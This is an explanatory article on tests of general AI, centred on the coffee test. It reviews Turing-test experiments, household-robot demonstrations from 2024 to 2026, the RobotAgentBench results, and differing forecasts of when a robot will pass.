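*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the body far more weight, citing evidence that embodiment is central to human cognition. Its measure of generality is

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

where each ability scores 0, 0.5 or 1. A program with perfect scores for reasoning and language but no ability to sense or move gets 0.5. So does a machine that moves perfectly and cannot reason at all. That is a strange result for a measure of generality, since a person who lost the use of their body would be a more general thinker than the formula allows.

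Metaculus takes a middle position. Nearly 2,000 people have contributed to its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030. According to Manifold's copy of the question, one unified system must meet every condition. Among other things, it must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions "when equipped with appropriate actuators". Developers can use the best actuators available, but the AI has to control them. One demonstration is enough, and developers can practise on the same kit, so the task lacks the coffee test's main difficulty, an unfamiliar house.

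### Earning money and passing for human

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a rival to Turing's test that also needs no robot. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) suggests giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make a million. The AI would devise a product, write a business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale online (Fortune, 2023). Suleyman said he wanted to know whether a machine could have a meaningful impact on the world, not whether it was "intelligent as such" (quoted in Information Age).

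The test resembles the director version of the coffee test, because the AI makes the plans and pays people to carry them out. Its setting is also unfamiliar, because nobody can fully rehearse a market. But a product can sell through luck, so one success would prove as little as making coffee in one easy kitchen. Morris and colleagues add that the test covers less than economically valuable work in general, and that an AI pursuing only profit might cause harm.

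Machines passed the conversational test first. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported an experiment that closely followed Turing's original design, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a language model on a split screen for five minutes, then decided which was human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 undergraduates and online recruits took part.

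When instructed to play a particular human character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked as the human by interrogators 73% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Llama's rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people it competed with. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The result for the models playing a character also held in a separate study with 15-minute conversations.

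*A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports a three-player experiment without a time limit, which the older GPT-4-Turbo failed. The two findings are compatible because the experiments used different models as well as different rules. Neither experiment used Metaculus's two hours of hostile questioning. Bergen observed that the successful models won by making mistakes as a person would, and concluded that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

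Hall had proposed the coffee test as an easier first step than Turing's test, but machines passed Turing's first. The experiment showed that a machine can converse fluently without a body, though it cannot settle Harnad's question of whether the words mean anything to the machine. An adult who can chat for five minutes can almost always learn to make coffee, but GPT-4.5 showed that one cannot assume the same of a machine. An examiner who wants to know whether an AI can work in a kitchen therefore has to test it in one.

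## How close robots have come to passing, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026, some robots could make coffee and others could do chores in homes they had never entered, but the best-known demonstrations showed these abilities separately. The coffee test requires both at once. It can be broken into six conditions:

1. The home is absent from the robot's training.
2. Nobody controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation).
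3. The robot finds the supplies itself.
4. It works a coffee machine it has not met before.
5. Somebody could drink the result.
6. It succeeds repeatedly.

The 2009 protocol does not state the sixth condition, but without it a company could film attempts until one worked.

### Robots that made coffee

In January 2024, Figure AI's humanoid robot, Figure 01, operated a pod coffee machine. The company said the robot had learned the task from about ten hours of video. The pod and the machine were in front of the robot, so it did not have to find anything.

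Researchers at the University of Edinburgh set a harder task for ELLMER, a robot arm directed by the language model GPT-4, and described the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In a laboratory, the arm opened a drawer to get a mug, scooped coffee and poured hot water, using a force sensor as well as a camera. Late in 2025 the start-up Sunday Robotics showed its wheeled robot, Memo, making espresso.

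The best evidence that a robot can make coffee reliably comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a general-purpose model from April 2026 that folds laundry, builds boxes and makes espresso. It made espresso about as well as an earlier model that the company had tuned for that task alone. However, the new model's training data included espresso-making.

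Ai and colleagues separately tested the robot in four kitchens absent from the training data, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions to tidy up, use the furniture and clean up spills. They also tested it with unfamiliar appliances. The robot loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer while a person told it what to do at each step. The researchers could then train the model on that coaching to generate the instructions without a person.

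The 2009 protocol forbids physical help but allows the robot to ask questions, so a robot might pass by getting detailed instructions from the householder. The householder, rather than the robot, would then be working out how to use the coffee machine, which is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

### How the robots learn, and why a new kitchen is hard

Most of these systems are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Engineers start with a network already trained on images and text. Roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that this training already covers what a teapot is and that somebody might want to fill it. A person then does the task hundreds of times by remote control, and the engineers train the network on the recordings.

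In the notation of Ai and colleagues, training looks for the network settings θ that maximise

E[log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)]

Here o stands for what the robot has recently seen and its joint positions, C for the instruction and any other context, and a for the next stretch of recorded movement. The engineers adjust the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot saw at the time. When it runs, π0.7 predicts 50 small movements, which last about one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, and then π0.7 predicts again from new images.

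If the robot learned to copy every recording equally, it would also learn the mistakes in them. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any errors. These labels let the model learn from clumsy attempts, and at run time the operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

This training rewards the network for matching what people did in the recorded situations. It does not guarantee transfer, the roboticists' term for success in new settings, such as a kitchen where the counter is higher and the machine has a lever instead of a button. Holson warns that even Physical Intelligence's impressive skills might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data.

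Developers can get that data by recording more homes or generating homes by computer. Another approach, which Sunday Robotics favours according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, is to start from a larger pretrained model and tune it on a small amount of high-quality data.

### Robots in homes they had never seen

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) introduced an earlier model and argued that the biggest challenge in robotics is generalization rather than agility, because every home has different objects in different places. Robots running the model put clothes in laundry baskets and made beds in homes that were not part of its training. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that the model learned from about 104 homes and performed nearly as well as one trained directly in the test homes. It often failed on the first try.

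Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks in February 2026 and found convincing transfer to new settings in only two, folding laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task. Robots had grilled meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and people had peeled and cut the ingredients for the most capable system. Cooking is also less forgiving than tidying because some mistakes, such as burning an onion, can't be undone.

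Making coffee is much simpler than the cooking task in the review, which required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. But a robot using an unfamiliar coffee machine has to work new controls, which Rivière and Denain list among the problems that even the best household robots had not solved. They also report that Sunday claimed its robot Memo could handle cutlery in houses it had not seen before, but the claim did not cover making espresso.

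Figure ran a much larger test of transfer in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), called "doing work in unseen places" the holy grail of robotics and announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes"), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, gives the rules. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, without new training for the homes or their objects. Tidying counted only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys. Figure gave no partial credit, and any safety intervention by a person meant failure.

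The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical model that had not first been trained on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. Both had practised the three chores elsewhere, so the test shows that a robot can do a familiar chore in a new home, but not that it can work out a new chore there.

Apple trained HALO, a system for controlling a humanoid robot, on 300 hours of simulated movement in 1,000 artificial rooms (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026, *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*). It then succeeded in 91% of 360 trials across six real home environments that nobody had scanned or mapped. The tasks were walking to a named object, sitting on a chair, stepping through a half-open door, crouching, crawling under a table and pushing a box.

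HALO addresses the first condition, the unseen home, and much of the navigation Wozniak described in 2007. It does not address making the coffee, because the robot never had to grasp or pour anything, and the artificial rooms were living rooms, offices and bedrooms, not kitchens.

Hu and colleagues also tested how the number of training rooms affected the robot's ability to sit on a chair in new simulated rooms. It succeeded 43% of the time after training in one room, 64% after ten, 81% after 100 and 84% after 1,000. Most of the gain came from the first hundred rooms, which is encouraging for getting robots to find their way around unfamiliar houses. Learning to use coffee machines may take more variety, because the machines differ in how they work as well as in where they stand.

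Robots are also more likely to fail on long errands. If a robot completes each step 91% of the time and cannot retry, it finishes a ten-step errand only 39% of the time. HALO's success rate fell to 50% when it had to crouch under an obstacle, walk to a box and push it. In three of the five failures, the robot came out of the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never saw it.

| Robot | Unseen home | No teleoperation | Finds supplies | Unfamiliar machine | Makes coffee | Repeated success |
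|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 01 (2024) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not shown |
| ELLMER (2025) | No | Yes | A mug in a drawer | No | Yes | Only in one laboratory |
| Memo (2025) | Not for espresso | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| π0.5 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Finds items to tidy | Not tried | No | Yes, with retries |
| π0.7 (2026) | Not for espresso | Yes | Not for espresso | Air fryer, with coaching | Yes | Yes |
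| Helix 2.5, Figure (2026) | Yes | Yes | Finds scattered toys | Not tried | No | 56% of trials |
| HALO (2026) | Yes | Yes | Finds named objects | Not tried | No | 91% of trials, no grasping |

Wikipedia has described the coffee test as "substantially approached", which is fair only in the sense that robots have met most of the conditions one at a time. None in the table has nearly passed, because none made coffee in an unseen home, and the only unfamiliar appliance was one that a person first explained.

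On 5 December 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a humanoid had cooked a burger and cleaned up afterwards in one continuous take, which Tau Robotics showed at up to four times normal speed. A continuous take rules out hidden cuts, but one demonstration cannot show how well the robot would work in another kitchen.

### RobotAgentBench

Company demonstrations are hard to compare because each company chooses its own tasks. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested many systems on the same household tasks in October 2026. It copied one real home into a simulator, rearranged it into 50 layouts, and ran every system 30 times on each task, varying the lighting, furniture and starting positions. The robot was an AgiBot G1, which has two arms on a wheeled base.

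One of the tasks is to prepare a cup of coffee. A machine, an empty cup and a bag of beans are on the counter. The robot has to put the cup under the outlet, pour the beans into the machine, press a button to start and again to stop, and take the cup out without spilling much. A longer task adds loading a pastry into an air fryer and taking it out. Mao and colleagues report only an average score over all 26 manipulation tasks, with no separate score for either of these. The best system averaged 42.5 out of 100.

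In that system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planned the work, wrote code to move the robot and checked the results. It could also call a vision-language-action model for movements such as grasping. For example, the code might bring the gripper close to an object, and the vision-language-action model would then pick it up.

The hardest part of the benchmark has four open-ended scenarios: preparing dinner, hosting guests, preparing to leave and tidying the room. The robot gets a general request and notes about the household, but no list of tasks. In one example, it has to identify Ryan's usual dinner, a warmed beef meal and fresh coffee, then prepare both and clear the table.

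| System | Average over five skill tests | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Best vision-language-action model alone | 18.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, code only | 31.0 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, code only | 33.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, code only | 39.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, code only, after ten rounds of improving its own tools | 42.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra with a vision-language-action model | 48.5 | 15.4 |

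The two scores in the first row belong to different models. All the scores include partial credit, so the best system, at 15.4, earned about 15% of the available points but may have finished far fewer than 15% of the dinners. The π0.5 model, which had tidied unfamiliar homes for its makers, scored 1.1 on the open-ended scenarios even after Mao and colleagues trained it further on their own demonstrations. Models of this kind mostly stood idle or moved at random because nobody had told them what to do.

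Mao and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra's code-only agent on a matched set of scenarios in simulation and in the real home. It scored 8.7 in simulation and 6.0 on the real robot. Its manipulation score fell by about the same number of points, from 35.8 to 33.0, a much smaller proportional drop. The simulator therefore somewhat overstates the robot's performance, but both scores are so low that this hardly affects the conclusion.

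The agents were better at deciding what to do than at doing it. When the task was only to touch the object that suited a person's stated needs, such as a sweet cola without sugar, Gemini's agent was right 80% of the time, but it scored 29.2 on manipulation. Across the three code-only agents, 82% of the identified problems were movements that the robot could not make or did not complete properly, and only 15% were errors in code or in the use of the controls. These results give some support for scoring reasoning and physical skill separately, at least for current systems.

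For a robot that only has to make coffee, the benchmark is easier than the coffee test in several ways. The vision-language-action models were trained on 50 recorded demonstrations of each short task in the same home. The supplies are on the counter, and the robot gets a map that fills in as it explores. It also does not have to tell a householder at the door why it has come.

The open-ended scenarios are harder than the coffee test because the robot must first discover that somebody wants coffee and must also do other chores. They end if the robot makes no progress for two minutes of simulated time, whereas the 2009 protocol sets no time limit. Some of the separate robustness tests are also harsh, including one in which a human hand pushes the coffee machine away while the robot is pouring in the beans. A robot that scores low on the scenarios could therefore still pass the coffee test,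 but one that struggles in a home it has trained in is unlikely to do well in a stranger's home.

### Holson's challenges and Brooks's doubts

Progress on individual chores has repeatedly been faster than expected. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a shirt. He expected the hardest to take a year or 18 months. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, and its robots washed windows and spread peanut butter. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says they are at least six years away.

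The achievement looks narrower because, according to Rivière and Denain, the company collected up to nine hours of new data for most of the tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. In the coffee test, the robot gets no practice in the house.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who argued in 1990 that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence, doubts that current methods will give robots skilful hands. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he pointed out that human hands rely on thousands of touch sensors, while companies were training robots mainly on video. He remained sceptical in his predictions for 2026.

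Holson's experience counts against part of this argument. He had also thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A wrist camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model can estimate the force from that. Still, a success rate of 52% is low enough that Brooks could still be right about reliable dexterity. Hu and colleagues also found that HALO did worse at tasks involving contact when the object left the camera's view, and they suggest adding touch sensors.

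Brooks and Holson both worry about the safety of legged robots. A walking robot needs a lot of energy to keep its balance, and it falls over if it loses power. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, which would be enough for the coffee test in any home without steps.

### Forecasts and their wording

Forecasts of when a robot will pass differ by years, partly because they cover different achievements. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when a robot would make coffee in three unfamiliar places without a mistake. The median answer was 2034, according to second-hand reports. On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, one documented success is enough. In May 2026 its traders gave a 73% chance of that happening before 2029.

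The difference in wording greatly affects a robot's chance of passing. Suppose a coffee robot were as reliable in new homes as Figure's robot was at its chores, with a 56% chance of success in each. If it visited three homes and the results were independent, it would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.44³), which would satisfy Manifold's condition. It would have only an 18% chance of succeeding in all three (0.56³), as the panel's condition requires. For an even chance of three successes in a row, it would need to succeed in about 79% of homes.

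It is much less certain how many years that improvement would take. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009 but that he could not buy a ride until 2024. If household robots took even half as long to go from a first success to reliable service, the wording of the questions alone could explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Rivière and Denain's review gives a reason to expect faster progress, since a household robot, unlike a car on a motorway, can be slow and still be useful. Manifold's traders and the institute's experts might also disagree even if they answered the same question, which could account for some of the gap.
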